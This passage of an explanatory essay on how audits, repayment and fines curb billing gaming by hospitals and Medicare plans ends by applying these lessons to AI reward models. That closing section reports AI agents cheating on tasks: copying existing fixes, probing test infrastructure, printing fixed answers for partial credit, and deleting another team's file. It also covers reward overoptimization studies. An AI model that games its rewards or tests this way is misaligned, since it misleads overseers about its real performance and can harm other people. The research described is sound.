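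The deterrence formula would have predicted little effect. An earlier conference paper by the same team, *Does the Adoption of EMR Systems Inflate Medicare Reimbursements?*, gives the average 2012 payment for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as $4,865 without complications and $7,900 with a major one. An auditor who finds upcoding takes back only the difference of about $3,035. At a 4 percent audit rate, the hospital loses an average of $121 per false code and keeps $2,914. One explanation for the larger effect is that copied text is easy to find once an auditor knows to look for it, so the chance of discovery for those records was far above 4 percent. Another is that auditing made hospitals cautious about all their coding, including correct diagnoses.

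The larger dispute is over whether the extra complexity was false. Joiner and Lin (2025), in *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?*, point out that inflated bills and more complete records look the same in claims data. They therefore used the findings of recovery audits, in which an auditor compares the bill with the chart. Hospitals with electronic records had about the same rate of overpayments as others, but fewer underpayments. Hospitals with advanced systems had 11.7 percent fewer on average, according to UMass Amherst, where Lin works. This suggests that the software helped hospitals bill for conditions they had previously forgotten to record.

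Audit findings are better evidence than claims on this question, but they depend on what auditors can detect. If a doctor copies an examination from another patient's chart, the chart supports the code, and an auditor who doesn't notice the copying will find nothing wrong. That would produce the pattern Joiner and Lin found even if some of the notes were false. The $1 billion is therefore best read as an estimate of all the extra billing that came with the software, an unknown part of which was upcoding.

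### The NHS coding audits

England audited hospital coding on a different model, which aimed to improve the data rather than recover money. Auditors recoded a sample of patients' records from the original notes and compared the result with what the hospital had billed. They published the error rates and gave them to regulators.

The Audit Commission, the public spending watchdog, first ran a pilot at 12 hospital trusts. Public Finance's *Studies find high coding errors for payment by results* (2006) reported that the Commission found some trusts trying to maximize their income through coding, but within the rules and without fraud. Mistakes left seven trusts underpaid by a total of £21,453 and five overpaid by a total of £59,922, of which £44,450 went to one trust.

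The Commission then extended the audits to every acute hospital trust. In the first full year, auditors checked about 300 episodes of care at each trust and 50,000 in all (Peskett, Davis and Saunders, 2008, *Findings of the national PbR data Assurance Framework*).

| Year | Records with the wrong payment | Net effect on payments | Trusts checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 9.4% | Close to zero | All acute trusts |
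| 2008–09 | 8% | 0.1% | All acute trusts |
| 2012–13 | 8.0% | 0.3% undercharge | 78% of trusts, in areas that local payers chose |
| 2013–14 | 7.1% and 9.5% | 0.1% undercharge | 10 random trusts (7.1%) and 40 at-risk trusts (9.5%) |

Error rates ranged from 0.3 to 52 percent across trusts in the first year, according to *Audit finds no proof of coding gaming*, from the British HFMA (not the American body with the same initials). In 2012–13, errors came to 3.9 percent of the value of the inpatient care that auditors checked, but overcharges and undercharges nearly canceled out, leaving a net undercharge of 0.3 percent. Overcharges must therefore have been about 1.8 percent of that value and undercharges about 2.1 percent.

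A balance between overcharges and undercharges suggests carelessness. A coder who misreads a chart is about as likely to lose the hospital money as to gain it, whereas a coder who is upcoding makes errors that favour the hospital. Suppose auditors check 1,000 records and find 40 mistakes that each overcharge by £1,000 and 40 that each undercharge by £1,000, for a net effect of zero. If the hospital had also upcoded 30 records by the same amount, the auditors would have found a net overcharge of £30,000. The Audit Commission's head of health concluded after the first year that there was "no real evidence of any systematic gaming or upcoding."

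The auditors' examples support that reading. In one case in the Audit Commission's *Payment by Results Data Assurance Framework*, a coder left out a patient's Parkinson's disease, and the trust charged £2,050 instead of £3,336. CHKS, the company that carried out the later audits, found in *The quality of clinical coding in the NHS* (2014) that omissions made up nearly half of all errors in recording patients' other illnesses. At 48 percent of trusts, coders relied mainly or entirely on discharge summaries, which were often incomplete.

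These omissions also weaken the argument from balance. If coders working from poor summaries tend to leave things out, honest errors should add up to a net *under*charge. A net effect near zero could then mean that some upcoding offset the omissions. The audits also compared codes only with the notes. CHKS reported that doctors did not separate relevant conditions from irrelevant ones when writing notes, and that auditors accepted as relevant whatever the notes contained, so an exaggerated note would have passed. The audits make it unlikely that coders were inventing diagnoses on a large scale, but they can't rule out subtler inflation by the people who write the notes.

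The choice of sample also affected the direction of the errors. In 2013–14, half of each trust's sample came from an area that the auditors had chosen nationally, and this half had a net undercharge of 0.7 percent. Local payers chose the other half, often because they had concerns about the bills, and it had a net overcharge of 0.5 percent.

It is even harder to tell whether the audits improved coding. Russell (2009) reported that payment errors fell from 9.4 to 8 percent and wrong clinical codes from 16.5 to 12 percent. But every trust was audited, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without the audits. Coders were also gaining experience with a payment system that was only a few years old. The samples then changed so much that later figures are not comparable. The Commission could have measured the effect at little extra cost by starting with a random half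 of trusts and adding the rest a year later.

### Random and targeted checks

The number of records to check depends on the purpose of the audit. A few hundred are enough to measure a hospital's error rate. If auditors draw 300 records at random and 9.4 percent are wrong, the margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points either way. That margin is nearly the same whether the hospital treats 10,000 patients a year or 100,000. With 38 records, the smallest sample at any trust in 2012–13, the margin for an 8 percent error rate is almost 9 points, which is too wide to be useful.

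How well audits *deter* false records depends on the share of records checked, and 300 out of 100,000 is only 0.3 percent. Auditors usually address this by targeting suspicious records. Suppose they can check 40 of a hospital's 1,000 stays, and software flags 100 stays as suspicious. The table shows the chance that a stay is checked and the fine that would deter a false record worth $5,000.

| How auditors use 40 checks | 100 flagged stays | 900 other stays |
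|---|---|---|
| At random | 4%, $120,000 | 4%, $120,000 |
| All on flagged stays | 40%, $7,500 | 0%, no fine is enough |
| 30 on flagged stays, 10 on the rest | 30%, about $11,700 | 1.1%, $445,000 |

Targeting makes a realistic fine possible for the flagged stays. But a hospital that learns what the software looks for can move its upcoding to the other 900. Ten random checks are far too few to deter that directly, but auditors can combine the results from many hospitals to see whether errors are growing among unflagged stays, and then change what they flag.

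Targeting also works only as well as the signals used to choose where to audit. The NHS auditors compared trusts on 23 indicators of data quality. In 2013–14, the trusts they considered at risk had wrong payments in 9.5 percent of cases, against 7.1 percent at trusts chosen at random. (CHKS also gives an overall average of 7.0 percent, which does not fit with either figure.) Targeting found about a third more errors per record, which is a modest gain, and the comparison included only ten random trusts. The results of a targeted audit also don't represent the whole system. Recovery auditors in the United States found six times as many overpayments as underpayments, but they had used software to search for overpayments.

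### Announced checks

Bevan and Hood describe English hospitals that added staff and cancelled operations while the government measured emergency waiting times. The hospitals could do this because they knew the dates in advance. An audit of the records would have found nothing wrong, since patients did wait less during the measured period, but the figures were misleading about the year as a whole. If a hospital treats 95 percent of patients within four hours during one measured week and 80 percent during the other 51, its true result for the year is 80.3 percent. Measuring all year removes the problem, and so does choosing the weeks at random and keeping them secret until they are over.

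Advance notice does less damage when auditors check old records, because the hospital has already written them. Medicare's recovery auditors could go back three years. Hospitals can, however, exploit knowing which records auditors will never check. The two-midnight rule gave them this information, and Shi found that admissions seemed to rise among patients who arrived before midnight, whose stays had become safer from audit. Hospitals do not appear to have falsified arrival times, though. Shi found no bunching of arrivals just before midnight, probably because staff record the time as soon as a patient walks in. Shi also found no extra charges or procedures to suggest that hospitals were stretching stays to reach a second midnight.

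When Medicare paused most of the audits in 2014, admissions did not rise again. Hospitals had already bought the software, and they could not rule out a later audit of those years. Shi suggests that Medicare may be able to audit heavily at first and less later. That would be cheaper than constant auditing, but the evidence covers less than two years of reduced checks, and this approach would probably work less well against profitable upcoding than against careless admissions.

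Bevan and Hood argue for making the general rules public but keeping the timing and details of checks uncertain. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the location but not whether the camera is on. They also recommend random in-person visits, because staff often tell inspectors things that aren't in any record. According to research they cite, inspectors in American and Australian nursing homes rarely complete a visit without a useful tip from an employee.

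Uncertainty is of little use if nobody checks the figures. During the years of England's star ratings, no one systematically audited hospitals' self-reported figures. When the Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, it found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. The National Audit Office had earlier found that nine trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. In five of these cases, the changes came to light only after pressure from outsiders. Bevan and Hood suggest that audits were lacking because the government wanted to report improvement as much as the hospitals did. An auditor who answers to the officials who set the target may therefore be little better placed to find gaming than the hospital itself.

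## Repayment, reconciliation and fines

Auditors look for inaccurate records, but Medicare can also overpay hospitals whose records are accurate. Between 1998 and 2003, some hospitals collected about $3 billion too much by raising their list prices, which they were free to set. Medicare then fixed the formula they had exploited and gave itself a way to recalculate payments later and recover the excess. It has had much less success recovering overpayments from private Medicare plans.

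### How hospitals inflated outlier payments

The overpayments were outlier payments, Medicare's extra money for unusually expensive stays. Leaving out local adjustments, the formula is

outlier payment = 80% × (charges × cost-to-charge ratio − threshold − DRG payment)

Medicare pays nothing if the amount in brackets is negative. Charges are the hospital's list prices for everything the patient received. Medicare can't observe what the care cost, so it estimates the cost by multiplying the charges by the hospital's cost-to-charge ratio, which is its total costs divided by its total charges in an earlier year.

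Suppose a patient's charges are $100,000 and the cost-to-charge ratio is 0.4, so the estimated cost is $40,000. If the threshold and the DRG payment add up to $30,000, the hospital receives 80 percent of the remaining $10,000, or $8,000. If the hospital then raises all its list prices by half without spending more on care, the same patient's charges become $150,000. With the old ratio, Medicare estimates the cost at $60,000 and pays $24,000. Once Medicare updates the ratio to 0.267 ($40,000 divided by $150,000), the payment returns to $8,000.

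The ratio was typically three or four years old because it came from accounts that took years to finalize (Gupta, La Forgia and Sacarny 2024, *Turbocharging Profits?*). A hospital could therefore keep gaining as long as it kept raising its prices. The table uses invented figures to show the same $40,000 patient at a hospital whose charges grow by 15 percent a year while its costs stay flat.

| Age of the ratio | Estimated cost | Outlier payment |
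|---|---|---|
| Current | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| 1 year | $46,000 | $12,800 |
| 3 years | $60,835 | $24,668 |
| 4 years | $69,960 | $31,968 |

Hospitals that raised prices enormously could also exploit a rule for data errors. If a hospital's ratio was extremely far from the national average, Medicare assumed a mistake and substituted the average ratio of other urban or rural hospitals in the state. More recent data would not have prevented this, because Medicare would have discarded it. Suppose a hospital charges $400,000 for the patient whose care cost $40,000. Its true ratio is 0.1, but Medicare substitutes 0.4, estimates the cost at $160,000 and pays $104,000.

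### The warning in 1988

Commenters on a 1988 rule warned Medicare that hospitals might manipulate their charges, a decade before hospitals did so, according to the appendix to a later version of Gupta, La Forgia and Sacarny's paper (2025). Medicare agreed that the incentive existed but argued that the ratio would eventually catch up with higher charges, that other insurers and some states would restrain price increases, and that it could raise the threshold if charges rose generally. It also argued that outlier payments were too small a part of hospitals' income to justify the disruption.

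None of these protections worked. Medicare fell behind in settling hospitals' accounts, so the ratios took longer to catch up. It also moved money into this program from another that had paid for unusually long stays, which made the payments worth pursuing. Many other insurers based their payments on list prices, which added to the reward. Total revenue at the average gaming hospital rose by $67 million, of which only about $17 million was excess outlier payments from Medicare.

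Medicare raised the outlier threshold from $9,700 in 1997 to $33,560 in 2003, but it had not realized that rising charges were causing the growth in payments. A higher threshold also hurts hospitals that have done nothing wrong. For a patient who actually cost $50,000, with a DRG payment of $10,000, the change cuts the outlier payment from $24,240 to $5,152. A hospital willing to raise its charges again could make up the loss, and total outlier payments stayed above Medicare's target.

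### Which hospitals took part

Gupta and colleagues flagged hospitals in the top tenth for growth in both charges and the simulated share of outlier payments. To exclude growth caused by sicker patients or new payment rules, they calculated what Medicare would have paid for each hospital's 1995–96 patients as the hospital's charges rose, with the formula held constant.

For-profit hospitals made up about 15 percent of all hospitals but nearly 40 percent of the tenth whose charges grew fastest. Almost no government hospitals took part in the gaming. Gaming was also more common where the Balanced Budget Act of 1997 had cut Medicare payments most, and it clustered geographically. The Justice Department alleged that one New Jersey consulting firm had advised nearly a dozen hospitals to raise their charges. Still, most of the gaming hospitals that the team analyzed in detail were nonprofits. Knowledge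 at Wharton, the Wharton business school's magazine, reports that 78 were nonprofit and 42 were for-profit.

Those 120 hospitals are a subset of the ones the team flagged, and accounts of the study sometimes confuse the two groups.

| Number of hospitals | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 180 | All hospitals that the team flagged |
| 145 | Those left after it dropped government hospitals and any not open from 1994 to 2006 |
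| 120 | Those it could match with similar hospitals that had not gamed |
| 123 | Medicare's own count, by a different method |

The $3 billion figure covers the 180 hospitals, as Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, makes clear. At nearly $17 million each, 180 hospitals would have gained about $3 billion, while 120 would have gained only about $2 billion. The institute's estimate of $12 billion from all insurers also fits 180 hospitals, at $67 million each. Medicare's count is close to 120 only by coincidence. Medicare never published a list of the hospitals it counted, and it used just three or four years of data, which makes it easier to mistake a temporary jump for gaming.

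The count of 180 depends partly on the cutoff the team chose. The team checked its method against 33 individual hospitals that the Justice Department had accused. The method flagged 26, cleared one and left six undecided. It therefore seems to catch most known cases, but this check can't show how often it flags an innocent hospital.

### What the 2003 repair achieved

In August and October 2003, Medicare told its contractors to use more recent accounts when calculating the ratio. It also set up a process, called reconciliation, for recalculating outlier payments later and recovering any excess. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Medicare also began auditing hospitals' accounts faster. Outlier payments dropped suddenly in 2004. At the New Jersey nonprofit with the most extreme gaming, 5.3 percent of patients had costs high enough for an outlier payment in 1997. The share rose to 22.0 percent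 by 2003, even though the threshold had more than tripled, then fell to 6.6 percent in 2004.

The more recent ratio is probably responsible for most of the improvement. As the worked example shows, it lowers payments whether or not a hospital changes its behavior. Faster audits shouldn't be counted separately, because the ratio came from settled accounts, and settling them sooner is one way to make the data more recent.

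Reconciliation recovers what a hospital still gains when Medicare uses newer but not current data. In the example with 15 percent growth, a year-old ratio still overpays the hospital by $4,800. If Medicare later recalculates the payment with the right ratio, the hospital has to return the excess. The threat of repayment may have persuaded hospitals to stop raising prices, but the sudden drop in 2004 isn't evidence of that, since fresher ratios alone would have produced a similar drop.

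Bad publicity is another possible cause. In October 2002, a financial analyst reported that Tenet, a large for-profit hospital chain, relied heavily on outlier payments, and a whistleblower's lawsuit and news stories followed. But the national drop came in 2004, and the New Jersey hospital's share was still 22.0 percent in 2003, so the timing fits the new rules better. Researchers could separate the two explanations by recalculating the 2004 payments with the old, outdated ratios. The recalculated payments would also fall sharply if hospitals had changed their charges, but would stay high if the new ratio caused the drop.

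### Whistleblowers and the Tenet settlement

The repair prevented further overpayments but did not recover the $3 billion. The government relied mainly on the False Claims Act to recover that money. This federal law prohibits knowingly submitting false bills to the government. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, and a court can award three times the government's loss.

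Whistleblowers were especially useful here because an audit of patients' charts would have found nothing wrong. The patients had received the care, and the bills used the hospital's real list prices. To show fraud, the government needed evidence of why managers had raised those prices. In a case against Beth Israel in New York, an executive had written of "feeling a bit giddy" at the prospect of $10 million in outlier revenue, and another had worried that Medicare would notice. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Tenet's managers had calculated exactly how much to raise charges to meet the company's earnings targets.

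Hospitals told a Senate hearing in 2003 that the problem was "flawed public policy, not fraud or illegal activity." Their argument had some merit, since Medicare had written the formula and had known since 1988 that higher charges would raise payments. In June 2006, Tenet agreed to pay more than $900 million to settle several allegations, including $788 million over outlier payments, so no court had to decide whether the company had broken the law.

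Though large, that settlement may not have taken away everything Tenet had gained. Gupta and colleagues classify 60 of Tenet's 94 hospitals as gaming. If each had gained the average of $17 million, Tenet would have collected about $1 billion from Medicare, more than it repaid. The actual gain could have been higher or lower, and Tenet also gained from other insurers. By 2006 much of the money had left the company. At the peak, its highest-paid executives received $92.5 million through stock options, and buybacks had transferred nearly $1 billion to shareholders. Those who owned the shares three years after the gaming ended bore the cost of the settlement.

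Many hospitals were never sued, because federal agencies mainly sued where a whistleblower had come forward. Tenet's 60 hospitals and the 26 others that the study matched to accusations make up 86 of the 180 flagged hospitals, so about half apparently faced no suit. Smaller cases also took years to resolve. Beth Israel settled for $13 million in 2012, nine years after Medicare had closed the loophole.

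Leder-Luis examined the Tenet case in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023), which Gupta and colleagues cite among studies showing the value of enforcement. The suit's own deterrent effect is hard to measure because Medicare changed the formula less than a year after the case became public. Any fall in Tenet's outlier payments after 2003 could have come from the new formula, the suit or both. The whistleblowers' evidence did add to the pressure on Medicare to close the loophole.

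### Recovering money from private Medicare plans

One extra diagnosis among the 20 most common conditions is worth an average of about $3,400 a year to a private plan, according to Fiedler, Graham and colleagues (2026) in *Brief of Economists and Health Policy Scholars as Amicus Curiae*, a court filing that supports the government. The record of a face-to-face visit must support every diagnosis. CMS checks this through risk adjustment data validation audits, which compare a sample of members' diagnoses with their medical records.

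For payment years through 2017, CMS audited about 5 percent of contracts a year, sampled 201 members from each, and tried to recover only the overpayments for those 201 people. Extrapolation would instead apply the sample's error rate to all the contract's members who are eligible for audit, which puts far more money at stake. Suppose a contract has 50,000 members and CMS overpays it by an average of $600 per member, or $30 million in total (invented figures). The table shows how much the plan should expect to repay.

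| What CMS recovers | 5% of contracts audited | All contracts audited |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments for the 201 sampled members | $6,030 | $120,600 |
| Overpayments for all members, by extrapolation | $1.5 million | $30 million |

Without extrapolation, even auditing every contract recovers only 0.4 percent of the money, which a plan could treat as a small cost of doing business.

CMS spent about $150 million on the audits for 2011 to 2013, which found an estimated $683.2 million in overpayments across the audited contracts. By the time CMS issued a new rule in 2023, it had recovered none of the overpayments, mainly because of a dispute over whether plans should be allowed some errors.

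CMS had announced such an allowance in 2012, and there is a good reason for it. CMS sets the price of each diagnosis from traditional Medicare claims, which also contain unsupported diagnoses. Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare have a diabetes code, but only 90 have diabetes, and each of those 90 costs an extra $3,000 to treat. The extra cost averages $2,700 per code, so CMS pays plans $2,700 for each one. A plan with the same 10 percent error rate receives $270,000 for 100 codes, which equals the extra cost of treating its 90 diabetic members. If auditors then take back $27,000 for the ten wrong codes, the plan is underpaid.

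Fiedler and colleagues answer that Medicare already adjusts all plans' payments for differences in coding, so the audits don't need to do it again. They also point out that an allowance would help only the plans that CMS happened to audit. Theirs seems the better argument about where to fix the problem, because if prices are too low, CMS can correct them for every plan, whereas an allowance lets each audited plan keep payment for a certain number of unsupported codes. But the argument relies on the general adjustment being accurate, and CMS had to stop relying on its own study of whether errors in traditional claims distort payments after critics challenged the study's methods.

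### The court case and the position in late 2026

CMS proposed in 2018 to extrapolate and to drop the allowance. Its final rule of February 2023 did both, starting with payments for 2018. For earlier years, the rule limited recovery to the members in each sample, so CMS gave up most of the $683.2 million. Humana, one of the largest private insurers, sued that September.

In September 2025, a federal district court in Texas vacated the rule because CMS had changed its reasons for dropping the allowance between the proposal and the final rule without giving the public enough notice. The judge also objected to the burden of applying the rule back to 2018, writing that plans could face "enormous unforeseen costs" because they had relied on the earlier policy (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits*). The court ruled on procedure, so it did not decide whether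 CMS may extrapolate under a properly made rule. The law firm Mintz (2025) observed that plans that had already repaid extrapolated amounts had done so under a rule that had since been vacated.

The government appealed in November 2025. The Health Lawyer's *Medicare Advantage Under Continued Scrutiny* (2026) described the case as still pending in July 2026. The latest filing listed in Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al v. Kennedy et al* is an insurance industry brief from May 27. CMS has said it will follow the district court's order while the order remains in effect.

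Meanwhile, The Health Lawyer reports that CMS is increasing its audits from about 60 contracts a year to 550, with audits for payment years 2020 to 2025 starting one after another between March 2026 and April 2027. In the table above, CMS is moving to the right-hand column but is stuck in the top row. Auditors continue to find large overpayments. In September 2026, the health department's inspector general put overpayments at one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan at almost $180 million over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*).

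On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed new audit rules. It expects them to bring in about $9 billion for each payment year (EconoTimes, 2026, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*). They are part of a larger anti-fraud proposal that CMS says will save $90 billion over ten years (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*). The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

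The $9 billion estimate only makes sense if CMS recovers money for members outside its samples or samples far more people. If it audited 550 contracts and sampled 201 members from each, it would need to recover about $81,000 per sampled member, but Medicare paid plans an average of about $15,400 per member in 2025. The estimate therefore depends on the same kind of legal authority that CMS lost in 2025.

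Whistleblower suits have also recovered some money from private plans. The Health Lawyer puts False Claims Act settlements with plans at nearly $1 billion since 2010, while CMS estimates that unsupported diagnoses cost Medicare about $17 billion a year. The law would not reach all of those diagnoses, because some are honest errors or true conditions that a doctor failed to document.

CMS has also tried to avoid paying for doubtful diagnoses in the first place. Under a policy announced in April 2026 for 2027 payments, a diagnosis counts only if the plan can link it to a face-to-face visit. This excludes codes that plans add from a separate review of old charts. Like the more recent ratio in the outlier formula, the policy removes a source of profit without a lawsuit or a repayment demand. It doesn't exclude exaggerated diagnoses that doctors record during visits, so CMS still needs to audit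 those.

### What makes a repayment threat credible

The outlier and private-plan cases are not controlled comparisons, but they show why hospitals or insurers might discount a threat to take money back. The amount a plan expects to repay, in today's money, is roughly

overpayment × chance of an audit × share recovered × chance of surviving in court ÷ (1 + interest rate)^years

Suppose CMS is certain to audit the plan with the $30 million overpayment and demands all of it, and interest rates are 5 percent. If the demand has an even chance of surviving in court and repayment comes after eight years, the threat is worth about $10.2 million today. If the chance is 90 percent and repayment comes after two years, it is worth $24.5 million. If CMS can recover overpayments only for the 201 sampled members, the threat is worth about $109,000, even with no legal risk and a two-year wait. CMS therefore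 first needs to be able to recover the whole overpayment. After that, how seriously a plan takes the demand depends on how quickly CMS can collect and how likely the demand is to survive in court.

Even the $24.5 million leaves the plan $5.5 million better off than if it had coded honestly. Charging interest would remove the benefit of delay, and a fine could offset the chance of escaping repayment, just as fines deter false records when auditors check only some of them. But False Claims Act penalties require evidence that the plan knew its claims were false, which is hard to prove when the rule is vague.

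Reconciling an outlier payment requires no such evidence. Medicare recalculates the payment with the correct ratio, and the hospital owes the difference whether it raised its prices to game the formula or for some other reason. The hospital can work out the bill in advance. Private plans and CMS, by contrast, have argued since 2012 over what counts as an overpayment. A designer who wants to recover money should publish the recovery formula, including any allowance for error, before making the first payment it covers.

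## Applying the measurement lessons to reward models

A reward model's score can rise without better answers, just as a hospital's readmission rate can fall without better care. Test results, another common reward in AI training, can also improve without better programs.

Hospitals and models come to exploit a flawed reward in different ways. A hospital's managers weigh money against the law, their reputation and what their doctors will accept. Most hospitals never joined the outlier gaming of 1998 to 2003, although the formula would have paid any of them. Training has no step for weighing such concerns. The model produces outputs, the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats over tens of thousands of prompts. If one output in a thousand scores well because of a flaw in the reward, training makes outputs like it more likely, whether or not anyone intended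 to exploit the flaw.

Hospital evidence about deterrence and professional pride therefore applies poorly to reward models. Evidence about which scores can rise without better care should apply better, because it has more to do with how care is measured than with what motivates hospitals.

### When the score rises and quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard account of the problem. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in bulk, so the researchers used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold model's score peaked and then fell.

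In the simplest version, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gold score then followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would ordinarily write (the square root of a quantity called KL divergence), and α and β are constants for each reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is 0.8 at d = 1. It peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and by d = 4 it is back to 0.8.

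The smaller models must have had either rare, very large errors or a systematic tendency to overrate certain answers, because ordinary random error can't explain the fall in quality. If a score is true quality plus such error, picking the highest-scoring answers partly selects for lucky errors, but quality still rises, only more slowly than the score.

Training against an imperfect reward commonly, but not always, makes the true reward fall. When Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) did this in small artificial worlds, such as grids, for *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the true reward eventually dropped in 19.3 percent of experiments.

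How far a developer can usefully optimize against a reward model depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence the developer allows or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The rule fit their experiments closely, though these again used a large reward model in place of people. It implies that increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 11 percent. Hospital payers have no such formula, but the same reasoning suggests putting less money on a measure that rests on few patients.

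### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often leading AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
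|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of models with similar rates means little. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be due to chance.

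Other tests give different rates because they use different tasks and definitions. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, and all five cheated (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). The institute defined cheating as any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to reach the goal. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026).

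The measured rate of cheating also depends on how closely the evaluator looks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 records of 22 models attempting security challenges. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of the successes involved cheating. Earlier audits of Cybench, a set of such challenges, had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. The audits did not all cover the same models, so closer reading may not explain the whole gap. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes whose use a computer can detect, so it does not rely on readers. Its count is reliable for those loopholes but could miss an agent that exploits a different one.

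All these rates describe finished models, after any steps their developers took to discourage cheating. They don't show which feature of training was responsible. The useful evidence on that comes from experiments that change one feature at a time.

### What the reward counts

Just as Medicare's readmission rate doesn't count a patient who returns under observation, a reward based on software tests doesn't measure how a program came to pass them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the developers of the MiMo model, describes agents that were supposed to repair faulty software but instead found the existing repair. Some copied it from a newer release of the same package, and others downloaded the corrected source file. Leftovers from building the test environment could also reveal the solution. The tests pass in each case, so a reward that counts only passes is the same as it would be for an honest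 repair.

Kouremetis's audit allows the same kind of recount that Sabbatini and colleagues made for observation stays. The models' average pass rate was 41.5 percent, but without the cheated passes it was 26.1 percent.

He also tested stricter instructions. Listing the forbidden behaviors and warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the test's own infrastructure, and four models cheated more under some of the anti-cheating instructions. Hospitals' use of observation suggests that some gaming will shift to whatever the rule covers least. But the total fell by about three-quarters, so most of the cheating did not move to other methods. The experiment changed the instructions given to models that were already trained, so it can't show what they would have learned from training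 under those rules.

*Agnostics* (2025), a project on teaching models to program in less common languages, did change what it rewarded during training. Its usual reward was 1 for a program that passed every test. In the experiment, a program that ran without an error but gave the wrong output also received partial credit of 0.2. The model's reward from partial credit grew faster than its reward from full solutions. Many of its programs made no attempt at the problem and printed a fixed answer such as "0", often after the model had described it as a draft. Its rate of full solutions was ultimately well below that of a model in the same project trained without partial credit.

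This result could have been predicted from the hospital lesson. Running without an error usually goes with progress toward a solution, just as a fall in inpatient readmissions usually goes with fewer returns, but these links hold only until the reward depends on the measure. An incomplete count can also miss harm. In a tracker scenario that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A score based only on free space would have recorded a success.

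### Correcting for answer length

Answer length resembles recorded severity in risk adjustment, because the party being scored controls it and it can affect the score without affecting quality. The closest parallel is in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method in which the model writes several answers to each question. Training pushes the model toward answers that score above the group's average and away from those that score below it. GRPO divides each answer's push by the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

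*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that dividing the penalty for a wrong answer by its length favors long wrong answers. If the total penalty is 1, each token gets 0.01 in a 100-token answer and 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so training discourages the longer answer less. Similarly, a readmission counts for less when the hospital has recorded more diagnoses.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones when it trained under GRPO's rule. But question difficulty could also explain this, since hard questions can produce answers that are both long and wrong, just as sicker patients have both more diagnoses and more readmissions. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias is small under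 GRPO because the pushes toward right answers and away from wrong ones roughly balance. Under a later method, GSPO, the push toward right answers is stronger, and the same division makes answers shorter.

Developers can drop the division, but *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this makes training noisier. Medicare faces a similar trade-off when it ignores diagnoses that hospitals could inflate, because its adjustment becomes less complete.

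A reward model can also learn to favor longer answers if the people whose choices trained it tended to prefer them. One correction, ODIN, trains the reward model to score length and quality separately, and developers then use only the quality score. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested ODIN and other remedies on a small model, Gemma2-2B, with another AI model judging the results.

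| Training | Average answer length | Answers preferred to the starting model's |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 899 | — |
| Uncorrected reward | 2,008 | 0.1% |
| ODIN | 3,672 | 0.0% |

*The preference rates adjust for length.*

The correction produced the longest answers of any method in the comparison. A likely reason is that ODIN learned to separate length from quality on ordinary answers, and training then moved the model toward answers unlike those. Counting only a patient's first nine diagnoses could fail in the same way once hospitals adapted to the rule. Fu's test covers one small model and one group of settings, so ODIN may do better elsewhere. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, also found that a length correction did not reduce over-optimization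 and might have made it worse.

Fu and colleagues cite work by Wen's research group, which found that training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing. Persuasiveness is harder for developers to subtract from a score than length, which is easy to count.

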